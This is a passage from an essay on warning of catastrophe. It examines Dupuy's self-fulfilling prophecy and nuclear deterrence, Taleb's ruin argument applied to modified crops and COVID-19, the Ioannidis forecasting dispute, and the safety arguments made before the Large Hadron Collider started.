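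Suppose, for example, that 9,000 drivers would use a motorway if nobody made a forecast, and that one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. A forecaster who announces 9,000 cars will see only 4,500. If she announces 6,000, then 3,000 drivers stay at home and 6,000 turn up as she said, which makes her forecast a fixed point.

For Dupuy, the best example is French national planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. The economist Roger Guesnerie described its aim as finding an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough to make them bring it about. Dupuy tries reversing this aim, so that planners look for an image "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive and sufficiently credible to trigger the actions" that would prevent it.

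Dupuy sees that the new version refutes itself. If the forecaster announces the disaster, people prevent it, and if she announces that all will be well, they grow careless and it happens, so she is wrong either way. Unlike the traffic forecaster, she can't choose a number in between, because the disaster either happens or it doesn't.

### Nuclear deterrence and the accident

Dupuy looks for a solution in nuclear deterrence, which seems to have worked although the usual explanations of it fail. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (2021), he gives two reasons why it should not work. The first is that a government that had already suffered a nuclear attack would be insane to retaliate, since that would lead to both countries being destroyed, so its enemy has no reason to believe the threat. The second is that nobody can demonstrate the punishment. Criminal law deters people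 partly because some offenders break it and others see what happens to them, but the first failure of nuclear deterrence might leave nobody to learn from it.

This leads to what Dupuy calls the prudential paradox. Timothy Bryar explains in his review *MAD Thinking* that nuclear deterrence has to work perfectly, but if it does, it no longer deters, because the war it is supposed to prevent stops being credible.

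Some strategists answer that nuclear weapons deter by existing, whatever anyone threatens or intends. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of mutually assured destruction, thought deterrence works well partly because people fear it may fail in a crisis. Dupuy goes further and holds that the catastrophe must be part of the future to frighten anyone in the present.

To allow for that, Dupuy qualifies his formula. People should aim at an image of the future that makes them prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident." He writes ε for the very small probability of the accident and claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. If ε were zero, nothing in the future would frighten anyone, and deterrence would stop working.

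Dupuy cites near misses as evidence that a catastrophe can affect people without happening. During the Cold War, he says, the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy asks whether the scares themselves protected us by preventing complacency. He compares them to his shock on realising that his daughter had taken the Air France flight from Rio to Paris the day before the same flight was lost at sea. He doubts that he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a month earlier.

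Scares plausibly make people careful. But we can't use the historical record to decide whether Dupuy or McNamara is right, because we would expect many scares and no war on either account. Brodie's explanation also doesn't require a fixed future, only that leaders think war *might* happen. Dupuy isn't recommending the arrangement, and he calls the mere possession of nuclear weapons a moral abomination.

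### Whether a fixed future can be prevented

Olivier Godard, the economist who found Jonas's version of precaution inconsistent, extended the charge to Dupuy. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), he argues that various forms of catastrophism are internally inconsistent, paying special attention to Jonas and Dupuy. He prefers the precautionary principle, which requires measures to be provisional and proportionate.

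The logical difficulty for Dupuy is easy to state:

1. If the catastrophe is fixed, nobody can prevent it.
2. If somebody prevents it, it was not fixed.
3. Dupuy wants people to prevent it by treating it as fixed.

Dupuy's plan seems to succeed only if people believe something false. He accepts much of this, saying that in projected time prudence can't take the form of prevention, because prevention assumes an event that could have happened but didn't.

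His best answer is that the fixed future isn't yet fully determinate. An event becomes necessary only by happening, but once it has happened, it was always necessary. Until then, he says, the future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, in what he calls a "superposition", a term from quantum mechanics. He includes the catastrophe to deter people and its absence to give them hope.

This is why Dupuy rejects as absurd a slogan that others have attributed to him, that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. He has in mind the French "collapsologists", who forecast the end of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain by 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such certainty makes disaster more likely because it leads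 people to give up, just as certainty of safety makes them careless.

The answer removes the contradiction, but only by giving up most of what "fixed" seemed to mean. If the future contains both outcomes and only time will tell which one happens, a listener learns little more than that the catastrophe may happen. Dupuy denies that ε measures the chance of taking a bad branch, since projected time has no branches. In 2020 he said that this kind of indeterminacy can't have a probability, but he still wanted the catastrophe's "weight" to be as small as possible. It is unclear what this weight could be if it isn't a probability.

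We can get most of what Dupuy wants in ordinary branching time, without a new theory of time. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if nobody gives a warning. If a forecaster announces 10%, people take strong precautions and reduce the chance to 0.5%. If the forecaster announces 1%, people take milder precautions and reduce it to 1%, so the forecast is right, and the remaining risk keeps them on their guard. The 1% forecast is a fixed point with a small ε.

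The example also shows a drawback of looking for a fixed point, since the accurate forecast leaves people in twice as much danger as the exaggerated one. Jonas's alarmist may therefore do more good than Dupuy's prophet, even though only the prophet turns out to be right. This gives someone giving a warning a reason to exaggerate, though people who catch him at it may ignore his next warning.

Dupuy could reply that an image of a fixed future moves people, whereas probabilities don't. He draws on a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah mourns in advance for the people who will die in the flood. A letter in *Inference* objects that Anders's strategy is too abstract, because it assumes that a change of conscience could be enough to change the world. We need psychology rather than metaphysics to learn whether mourning a future disaster makes people act or despair.

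Even if the method works, somebody has to choose which catastrophe to announce. In Stanford University Press' *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy says that when the stakes are beyond all human measure, we may hold that a catastrophe is bound to occur once it has become possible. He says this isn't fatalism, because people may be able to postpone it for ever. But if possibility is enough, any frightening scenario qualifies, and the criterion doesn't help anyone choose among them.

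Godard's objection to Jonas, which he repeated in a 2002 lecture published in *Crises et précaution* (2003), then also applies to Dupuy, because a test that every action fails can't help anyone choose. In Dupuy's formula, "scientific futurology" supplies the image of the catastrophe, so he too needs forecasts that can separate serious threats from fantasies.

### How to score a warning that worked

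Dupuy agrees that a conditional warning avoids the logical difficulty and raises no metaphysical one, though he doesn't count it as prophecy. His example is Bison Futé, the French service that tells motorists when the roads will be busy. It announces what the traffic would be if drivers kept to their plans. If they change their plans and the roads stay clear, the announcement was still true.

The difficulty that remains is one of evidence, because nobody can observe the traffic jam that drivers avoided. Suppose you think a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary. If it is real, it has a 90% chance of striking when nobody takes precautions and a 10% chance when people do. If it is imaginary, it never strikes. People take precautions, and nothing happens. The probability that the danger was real is now

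(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

When people take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the probability that the alarmist was right falls only slightly from 0.5. If nobody had taken precautions, the same outcome would have lowered it to about 0.09. People who mock the alarmist reason as if nobody had done anything. But the alarmist can't claim the outcome as proof that he was right either, since it is slight evidence against him.

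The year 2000 computer problem shows how other evidence can help. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent much of the late 1990s repairing them. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the quiet night. In this case, engineers could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on a spare machine and watching what the program did. If the program failed and the repaired version passed the same test, that was good evidence that the fault was real and the repair had removed it.

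Such tests couldn't show what would have happened to whole economies without repairs. Sceptics later pointed out that some countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. This is evidence against the most dramatic forecasts and some of the spending, but it isn't conclusive, because those countries may have relied less on old software or received corrected programs from foreign suppliers. The evidence supports the claim that many unrepaired programs would have failed, but gives much less support to the claim that civilisation was in danger.

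No one can run a trial nuclear war to test a warning, but people can check parts of it, for instance by looking at false alarms and at places where precautions lapsed. We learn most from these checks if the warner says beforehand what he expects them to show. Otherwise, if no catastrophe happens, he can claim the warning worked, even if there was never any danger.

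## Nassim Taleb's ruin argument for modified crops and COVID-19

Jonas and Dupuy both needed a way to tell a serious threat from a fantasy, and neither could do it without forecasting something. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, thinks he has a test that avoids forecasts. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he argued that rare events nobody saw coming shape history more than the events forecasters study, and he has harshly criticized forecasters ever since. He has also demanded severe limits on genetically modified crops and, in January 2020, early restrictions on travel to slow a new coronavirus.

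Taleb sees no conflict between warning of catastrophe and distrusting prediction. In *On single point forecasts for fat tailed variables* (2020), he writes that if he is uncertain about a pilot's skills, he gets off the plane. He doesn't have to predict a crash, because the uncertainty is reason enough to leave.

The example is persuasive partly because the plane is still on the ground, where a passenger with doubts can safely stay behind. That option is gone once the plane is in the air. So Taleb also needs a reason to think that holding back from a technology is safe in the way that staying in the terminal is.

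### Why repeated risks of ruin add up

Taleb made the argument most fully in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which he wrote with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. They start with a gambler, who may win his money back if he loses half of it but has to leave the casino if he loses it all, however good the next bet would have been. They call such an unrecoverable loss ruin, and for a species, ruin means extinction.

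Averages can hide the danger of ruin. Suppose a casino offers a bet that doubles your stake 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes all of it. On average each round nearly doubles your money (0.99 × 2 = 1.98), so an adviser who looks at one round at a time will tell you to stake everything every time. But if you do, your chance of having any money left is about 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. The average across all players stays high because the few who have never lost are extremely rich.

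If each exposure carries the same chance *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If people take a 0.1% risk of ruin 1,000 times, their chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 times, it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

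The arithmetic is correct, and it exposes a mistake. People often accept one risk after another because each is small, without adding them up.

But the total approaches certainty only if *p* doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose the first exposure carries a 0.1% risk and the risk halves each time, because engineers learn from every trial. The total then stays below 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% + … = 0.2%, however often people take the risk. *p* might fall like this in an industry that studies its near misses, but rise in one that keeps connecting its parts more tightly. We can't tell which from the formula, so we have to find out how the technology works.

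It also matters whether there is any danger at all. Suppose we think a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 0.1% risk of ruin each year. The chance of ruin over 1,000 years is then about 32%, and it can never exceed 50% however long we use the technology, because repetition doesn't make a harmless thing dangerous.

*Risky Business*, Read and Burnham's essay defending the 2014 paper, uses a man who jumps off a two-storey building to illustrate how risk accumulates. He may survive once, but if he does it often enough he will die. The essay also mentions a man who jumps off a footstool, who is very unlikely to die. He could probably do that every day for decades and survive. People who disagree about a technology usually disagree about whether using it is more like jumping off the building or the footstool, and counting the uses won't settle that.

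### Which harms can spread

Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and leave other dangers to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If I cross the road carelessly and a car kills me, the harm is local, because nobody else dies as a result, and others may even learn to be more careful. Taleb and colleagues also consider a small number of nuclear reactors a local danger, since an accident could be terrible but its effects would be limited.

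Taleb and his co-authors think scientists can often tell whether harm could spread by studying how a system is connected, even if nobody can say what the harm would be. This is their best answer to the objection that warning of catastrophe contradicts their distrust of prediction. A forester can't predict which lightning strike will start a fire, or when, but she can see that a fire will travel further through a forest without firebreaks. It is much easier to predict how the forest will behave in a fire than to predict the fire itself.

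Connected systems also tend to have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so human weight is thin-tailed. In a fat-tailed domain, most of the total harm comes from the largest event, so a long run of small events is a poor basis for predicting future harm.

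Taleb and colleagues argue that scepticism about models is a reason for caution. Suppose a model puts the benefit of a project at 5 on some scale, where anything below 0 is ruin. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ruin is less than one in a million. If we trust the model less and put the standard deviation at 2.5, the chance rises to about 2%, though the central forecast hasn't changed. So someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policy. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion with a more mathematical argument.

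I doubt this would satisfy a critic of forecasting, because the sum assumes that ruin is possible.

Doubting a manufacturer's claims about a new product doesn't show that the product could end civilisation. The symmetry objection also applies, because anyone who distrusts models of a new crop should be just as uncertain about feeding the world without it, unless there is some reason to trust older farming methods more.

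Taleb and colleagues find such a reason in nature's track record. The Earth has been through trillions of natural variations over three billion years, and they argue that we would not be here if those variations had carried much risk of ending life. But we could only exist on a planet where life had survived, so we would see a long record of survival even if it were due to luck. Nearly every species that ever existed has also gone extinct, so the record is less reassuring for eight billion people who depend on a few kinds of grain than it is for bacteria.

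### The case against modified crops

Taleb and his colleagues argue that genetically modified crops are a systemic danger. The plants can spread and cross-breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate them. Farmers grow them over vast areas, and nearly everyone eats something made from them. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were modified. Like Jonas, Taleb and his colleagues distrust large, fast changes. They say that an engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato skips the long trial in which traditional breeding removes harmful variations.

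This argument depends on a causal forecast, though not of a particular disaster, because a gene can spread without doing harm. Suppose a gene that protects a crop from a weedkiller gets into a wild plant. In a sprayed field, the plant now has an advantage, which is a problem for the farmer. In a meadow that nobody sprays, the gene doesn't help the plant. To conclude that the gene threatens global ruin, we need a reason to think the harm would keep growing as the gene spread and that nobody could contain it. The structure of the food system can't provide that reason without some biology.

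Taleb and colleagues cite the Irish potato famine, in which a disease destroyed a crop that was almost genetically uniform. Those potatoes were not engineered, so the example supports a warning against planting one variety of any crop everywhere, modified or not. Plant breeders can also put a modified trait into many varieties. Taleb and colleagues agree that monoculture is dangerous in itself, but think engineering makes it much worse. Yet breeders have also used radiation and chemicals since the twentieth century to produce random mutations, and they sell the results as conventional crops. If the problem with engineered crops is that they skip long testing in nature, crops bred this way should worry us as well.

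In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Its committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. It compared disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten modified foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly hadn't, and found no differences that suggested the food caused disease. Genes had moved into wild relatives, but the committee found no case in which this had harmed the environment. It also reported that weeds and insects had evolved resistance, a serious problem for farmers, and warned that long-term environmental changes are hard to trace to a cause.

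Taleb and colleagues had already argued that a lack of observed harm does not show that there is no hidden risk, just as one player's survival does not show that Russian roulette is safe. This is statistically correct. A technology with a 10% chance of causing ruin each year would still have a 12% chance of getting through twenty years without causing it, so a twenty-year record without ruin rules out only very large risks.

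But besides the years without observed harm, the committee also looked at what the added proteins do in animals and what happens when genes escape, which is evidence about whether a path to ruin exists. Taleb and colleagues argue that biologists are no more qualified to judge such risks than carpenters are to judge roulette. But a carpenter can help determine whether a roulette wheel is crooked, and biologists can likewise help determine whether modified crops could lead to ruin.

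Later experience with modified crops has not fully supported either side. Cotton that produces its own insecticide helped American farmers eradicate the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat cotton, by 2018. In India, the same insect evolved resistance to it and did serious damage. The Indian failure shows that engineers can misjudge how an ecosystem will respond. But it was gradual and confined to a crop and its pests, so farmers could see it happening and change what they planted.

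Critics of the 2014 paper also pointed to people who might go hungry without modified crops. Taleb and colleagues call this argument a deceitful strategy, like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say bad policy causes hunger, and that the corn Americans turn into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. Perhaps it could, but only after a government adopts a better policy. Instead of golden rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A, they suggest alternatives such as adding vitamins to food. Comparing these options is reasonable, but it requires estimating what each would do.

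The argument has also reached the courts. In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines stopped field trials of an insect-resistant aubergine on precautionary grounds. Read and Burnham welcomed this as the first time the precautionary principle had been a decisive basis for action against modified crops. In July 2016 the court set its ruling aside, without resolving the scientific dispute, because the trials had already ended. In 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals halted commercial growing of the aubergine and golden rice until their developers could prove them safe. A court can decide who has to prove what, which is largely what the 2014 paper is about, but its ruling doesn't change how dangerous the plants are.

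### The coronavirus note of January 2020

The ruin argument applies much better to contagious disease, where the harm clearly spreads. On 23 January 2020, Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported more than 500 confirmed cases in five countries and advised concern but not panic. A day later there were at least 830 cases in nine countries, with 26 reported deaths. Nobody knew how easily the virus spread, how many infections were mild, or whether people without symptoms could pass it on.

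Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published a short note, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, on 26 January, calling for immediate action. They recommended restricting people's movements early, while little was known about the virus, because contact tracing and isolation would be overwhelmed once infections were widespread. They argued that reducing travel would work even if scientists had misjudged the virus. This is sensible, because people who stay at home don't spread a disease by travelling, whatever its fatality rate.

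The note contains more forecasting than Taleb's reputation suggests. Norman and colleagues claimed that existing estimates of the virus's spread were too low, partly because a small early sample is likely to miss the few "superspreaders" who infect a great many people. They also thought estimates of its fatality rate were too low, because people die some time after doctors identify them as cases. They made a good guess in doubting that airport temperature checks would work if people without symptoms were infectious.

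Their point about deaths was correct, but they left out an error in the other direction. People with mild infections often don't see a doctor, so early counts miss them and make the disease look deadlier than it is. Ioannidis (2020), an epidemiologist at Stanford, told the US Senate in May that early reports had put the fatality rate at 3.4%, but mild infections had since proved very common. Norman and colleagues had written that practically all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse, but much of the uncertainty about fatality made the problem look worse than it was.

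They also wrote that failing to reduce mobility would "eventually cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one, and that growing travel was bringing the world close to a point where extinction becomes certain. They cited a mathematical model of predators and prey for this, but people, unlike the prey in such a model, can close borders and make vaccines. The recommendation doesn't depend on the extinction claim, which is a forecast about the distant future of a technological society, the sort that Popper and Taleb both tell us to distrust.

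### Ioannidis asks for better data

On 17 March, as governments began to close schools and businesses, Ioannidis (2020) argued in *A fiasco in the making* that they were acting without reliable evidence. He thought that anywhere from 0.05% to 1% of infected people might die, and that at the low end, locking down the world might be irrational. He compared it to an elephant that jumps off a cliff while trying to escape a house cat.

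Ioannidis wanted random testing to find out how many people had the virus. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied the next day, in an article that KFF Health News excerpts, agreeing that the data were poor but arguing that people knew enough to act. Both men made their arguments without a theory of ruin.

Ioannidis made forecasts too. He worked out that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. He also gave a pessimistic case, which he did not endorse, with as many deaths as the influenza pandemic of 1918. Like the alarmists he criticized, he warned of a possible catastrophe while admitting uncertainty. In the closing lines, which MedicalBrief reprints, he called the consequences of long lockdowns "entirely unknown" and added that billions of lives might eventually be at stake.

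Both men returned to the subject in June. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) collected predictions that had gone badly wrong. New York's governor had said the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but patients with the virus occupied 18,569 when admissions levelled off in April. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital had predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but the actual number was 896. They argued that the harm from acting on such forecasts included delayed cancer treatment, heart patients staying away from hospitals, and mass unemployment.

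Taleb replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because nobody should have been forecasting a single number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), noticed that Ioannidis and Taleb both distrusted the experts whom the media favoured. Ioannidis concluded from this that governments should stop relying on frightening forecasts, while Taleb concluded that they should act without waiting for any forecast.

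### Why Taleb says pandemics can't be forecast

Taleb's case rests on work with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in pandemics over the past 2,500 years and found extremely fat tails. In such a distribution, the chance that a pandemic kills more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to

*x*^(−α),

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, a death toll ten times as high is a tenth as likely, so pandemics of every size contribute about equally to the average. If α is one half, a toll ten times as high is still about a third as likely, and the largest pandemics contribute most of the average. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that α is below 1.

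With α at 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past events never stabilizes and can't guide a forecast. Pandemics can't kill more people than there are, so their true average must be finite, and Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call the risk "apparently infinite" in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, the longer version of Taleb's reply. But the average of 72 past pandemics still can't guide a forecast, because it depends mostly on the worst few, and the next one may be worse than any of them.

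Taleb and colleagues also explain why we should worry when we don't know how fast a disease spreads. Suppose infections grow for 30 days at either 10% or 30% a day, compounded continuously, and we think the two rates are equally likely. One infection becomes about 20 at the lower rate and about 8,100 at the higher rate, so the expected number is about 4,060. A forecaster who used the middle rate of 20% would predict about 400. The true rate is as likely to be above her estimate as below it, but the higher rate would add far more infections to her forecast than the lower rate would remove. This argument is much stronger than the one about crops, because we know that infections multiply.

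Ioannidis and colleagues objected that Cirillo and Taleb had studied only 72 outbreaks, famous because so many people died. They argued that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people each and left no record. Taleb and colleagues replied that researchers who study extremes are supposed to look at extreme events, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 outbreaks gave similar values of α.

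Each side is partly right. Leaving out small outbreaks needn't distort the shape of the tail much, because the largest events determine it, though resampling the same 72 outbreaks can't show that none are missing. But the omission does affect estimates of how likely a new outbreak is to become enormous. If one in ten recorded outbreaks became enormous, and there were 99 unrecorded small ones for each outbreak on record, the chance for a new outbreak would be one in a thousand. A government needs the lower figure to estimate how often it would close its borders unnecessarily.

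### How long uncertainty justifies caution

By June the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Ioannidis told the Senate that lockdown orders were justified at first. He and his co-authors accepted that "better-safe-than-sorry" measures are legitimate until scientists know how far a new disease has spread and how deadly it is. After that, they said, governments should abandon exaggerated forecasts.

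Taleb also softened his position slightly. In his June statement, he wrote that any source of uncertainty should make us take the most paranoid route. In the July version, he, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limited this claim to "serious uncertainty" and "some conditions", and added that there are frivolous claims of risk just as there are frivolous lawsuits. They thereby conceded that uncertainty alone is not enough, and that we first need to know that the danger is of a kind that multiplies.

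They still disagreed about whether learning more about a disease should make people relax. Taleb and colleagues say no, because the tail stays the same, and they compare relaxing to cutting back safety checks because few planes have crashed lately. Another of their comparisons fits better. They ask whether we should wait for an asteroid to arrive before finding out what it will do. We shouldn't, but if astronomers calculate that this one will miss, we can cancel the evacuation, even though asteroids in general are as dangerous as before. Once scientists know that a virus kills fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, they have similar grounds for relaxing about that virus, though it may still mutate.

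### What the pandemic's outcome can tell us

*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and reports more than a million deaths in the United States. People who took the January note seriously had good reason to feel they had been right. Bar-Yam said in The Currency's *Yaneer Bar-Yam* that black swans are not predictable but this event was. If so, Taleb's side had after all predicted that a contagious virus in a connected world could spread everywhere.

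Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 American deaths was too low by a factor of a hundred. He had attached conditions to it, and *The Ioannidis Affair*, an opinion piece defending him in Scientific American, stresses that his range extended to 1918 levels. The magazine later added a note to the piece regretting several errors. If 0.3% of all 330 million Americans had died, that would have been about a million people, so his guess about fatality was not absurd. His mistake was to assume that only 1% would catch the virus. In April, according to Science-Based Medicine, he thought that most American states were "very close to the peak, if not past the peak". Taleb's argument is strongest on this question of how far the virus would spread.

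The forecasters did not do well either. A later study, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. People most needed forecasts when cases were rising fast, but *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that during those periods in three of the waves, the ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

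Taleb and colleagues warn against judging forecasts this way, because people react to forecasts. They cite Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading expert on infectious disease, who said in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They call this a signal about what could happen if nobody acted, though the country still passed that figure in November. Their point is fair for forecasts of what would happen without precautions, but weaker for the Georgia model, which forecast the results of the policy that Georgia adopted.

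Still, the outcome can't show that the ruin argument was correct. Fifteen million people died, about one in 500, but humanity recovered, so the pandemic was not ruin by the 2014 definition. We also can't judge from one pandemic how often such warnings come true. Ioannidis and colleagues note that modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths from the 2009 swine flu, and 457 people died. Someone who demanded closed borders for every new virus would have been right in 2020 but wrong in many other years.

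Researchers also disagree about how many deaths the restrictions prevented and how much harm they did. Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in 2020 that restrictions had prevented about three million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. A later review by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 had reduced deaths by only about 3%. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what people would have done without orders. Flaxman's model attributes nearly all of the fall in infections to the restrictions, though many frightened people would have stayed at home anyway. Critics of the review object to its exclusion of some studies. Closed schools and postponed medical treatment also did harm, but it is hard to tell how much of that harm came from the orders rather than the disease.

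Taleb can fairly say that he had not asked for long lockdowns. He and his co-authors said the lockdowns resulted from the failure to quarantine travellers early, and warned that they could do lasting damage. New Zealand and Taiwan, which restricted travel early, had few deaths before vaccines arrived, though both are islands. Nobody knows whether the same policy would have worked in late January for countries that had land borders and had already let in infected travellers.

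A government could have decided in January whether to restrict travel, without any talk of ruin. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the outbreak would become a pandemic, and that early travel restrictions would have prevented it half the time. The restrictions were then worth having if they cost less than 2.5% of what the pandemic would cost, even though they would usually turn out to be unnecessary. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, reasoned from both sides in this way. They published a forecast of cases in March, admitted that it was very uncertain, and added that the risks were "far from symmetric". The figures of 5% and one half are guesses, and someone who puts the chance of a pandemic at one in a thousand will accept much less disruption. Taleb's argument about growth gives that person a reason to think the loss might be larger, but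 they still have to judge how likely it is and whether closing the border would help.

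## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Taleb and his colleagues argued that people who distrust a model should fear ruin more, but they assumed in their calculation that ruin was possible. In particle physics, experts calculated that a feared disaster was practically impossible, and people disputed how far to trust that calculation.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped machine at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study what comes out. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that a collision might produce something that would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had caused a similar scare in 1999.

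### How a collider might destroy the Earth

The fear at Brookhaven was mainly about strange matter. Ordinary atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down", and strange matter would also contain a third kind, "strange". Some physicists had speculated that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, and if a collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it (a "strangelet"), the lump might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet.

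Another possibility was that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

People's main worry about the LHC was that it might make black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity it can't, because gravity between particles is far too weak. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. The LHC might then produce microscopic black holes, each with about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that they would evaporate almost at once. However, no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this evaporation directly, so critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and a black hole settled inside the Earth.

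All of these are conditional predictions, and each depends on several unproven ideas in physics.

### Evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars

CERN asked a group of physicists to review the danger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relies mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. More than 3 × 10²² of them have hit the planet with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand runs of the LHC's entire programme. The Sun, which is larger, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

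The review acknowledges a gap in this comparison. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary atom, whatever it makes flies onward at great speed. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest. An electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. But a neutral one could pass through both. The Earth might therefore have survived billions of neutral black holes from cosmic rays and still be in danger from a slow one made in the LHC.

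Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars. These remains of stars are so dense that they would stop even a neutral black hole. The two physicists calculated how quickly a black hole would grow inside the Earth and inside a dense star, making every doubtful assumption in favour of fast growth in the Earth and slow growth in the star.

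Whether a black hole from the collider could harm the Earth depends on the distance within which extra dimensions would strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun will die before a black hole can do the Earth any harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. So if the distance were large enough to endanger the Earth, those white dwarfs would no longer exist. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

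This is an unusually good forecast about something that has never happened, so anyone who keeps warning about the LHC has to explain why the forecast isn't good enough.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offered an explanation that requires no new physics. They point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is probably much higher than one in a billion.

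Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

- *P*(*X*) is the chance of catastrophe, which is what we want to know.
- *P*(*X* | *A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- *P*(*A*) is the chance that the argument is sound, and *P*(not *A*) is the chance that it is flawed.
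- *P*(*X* | not *A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is again one in a thousand. This gives

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

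Making the report's figure smaller barely changes the total probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example still gives a total of about one in a million.

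A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but an argument can also be wrong without anybody retracting it.

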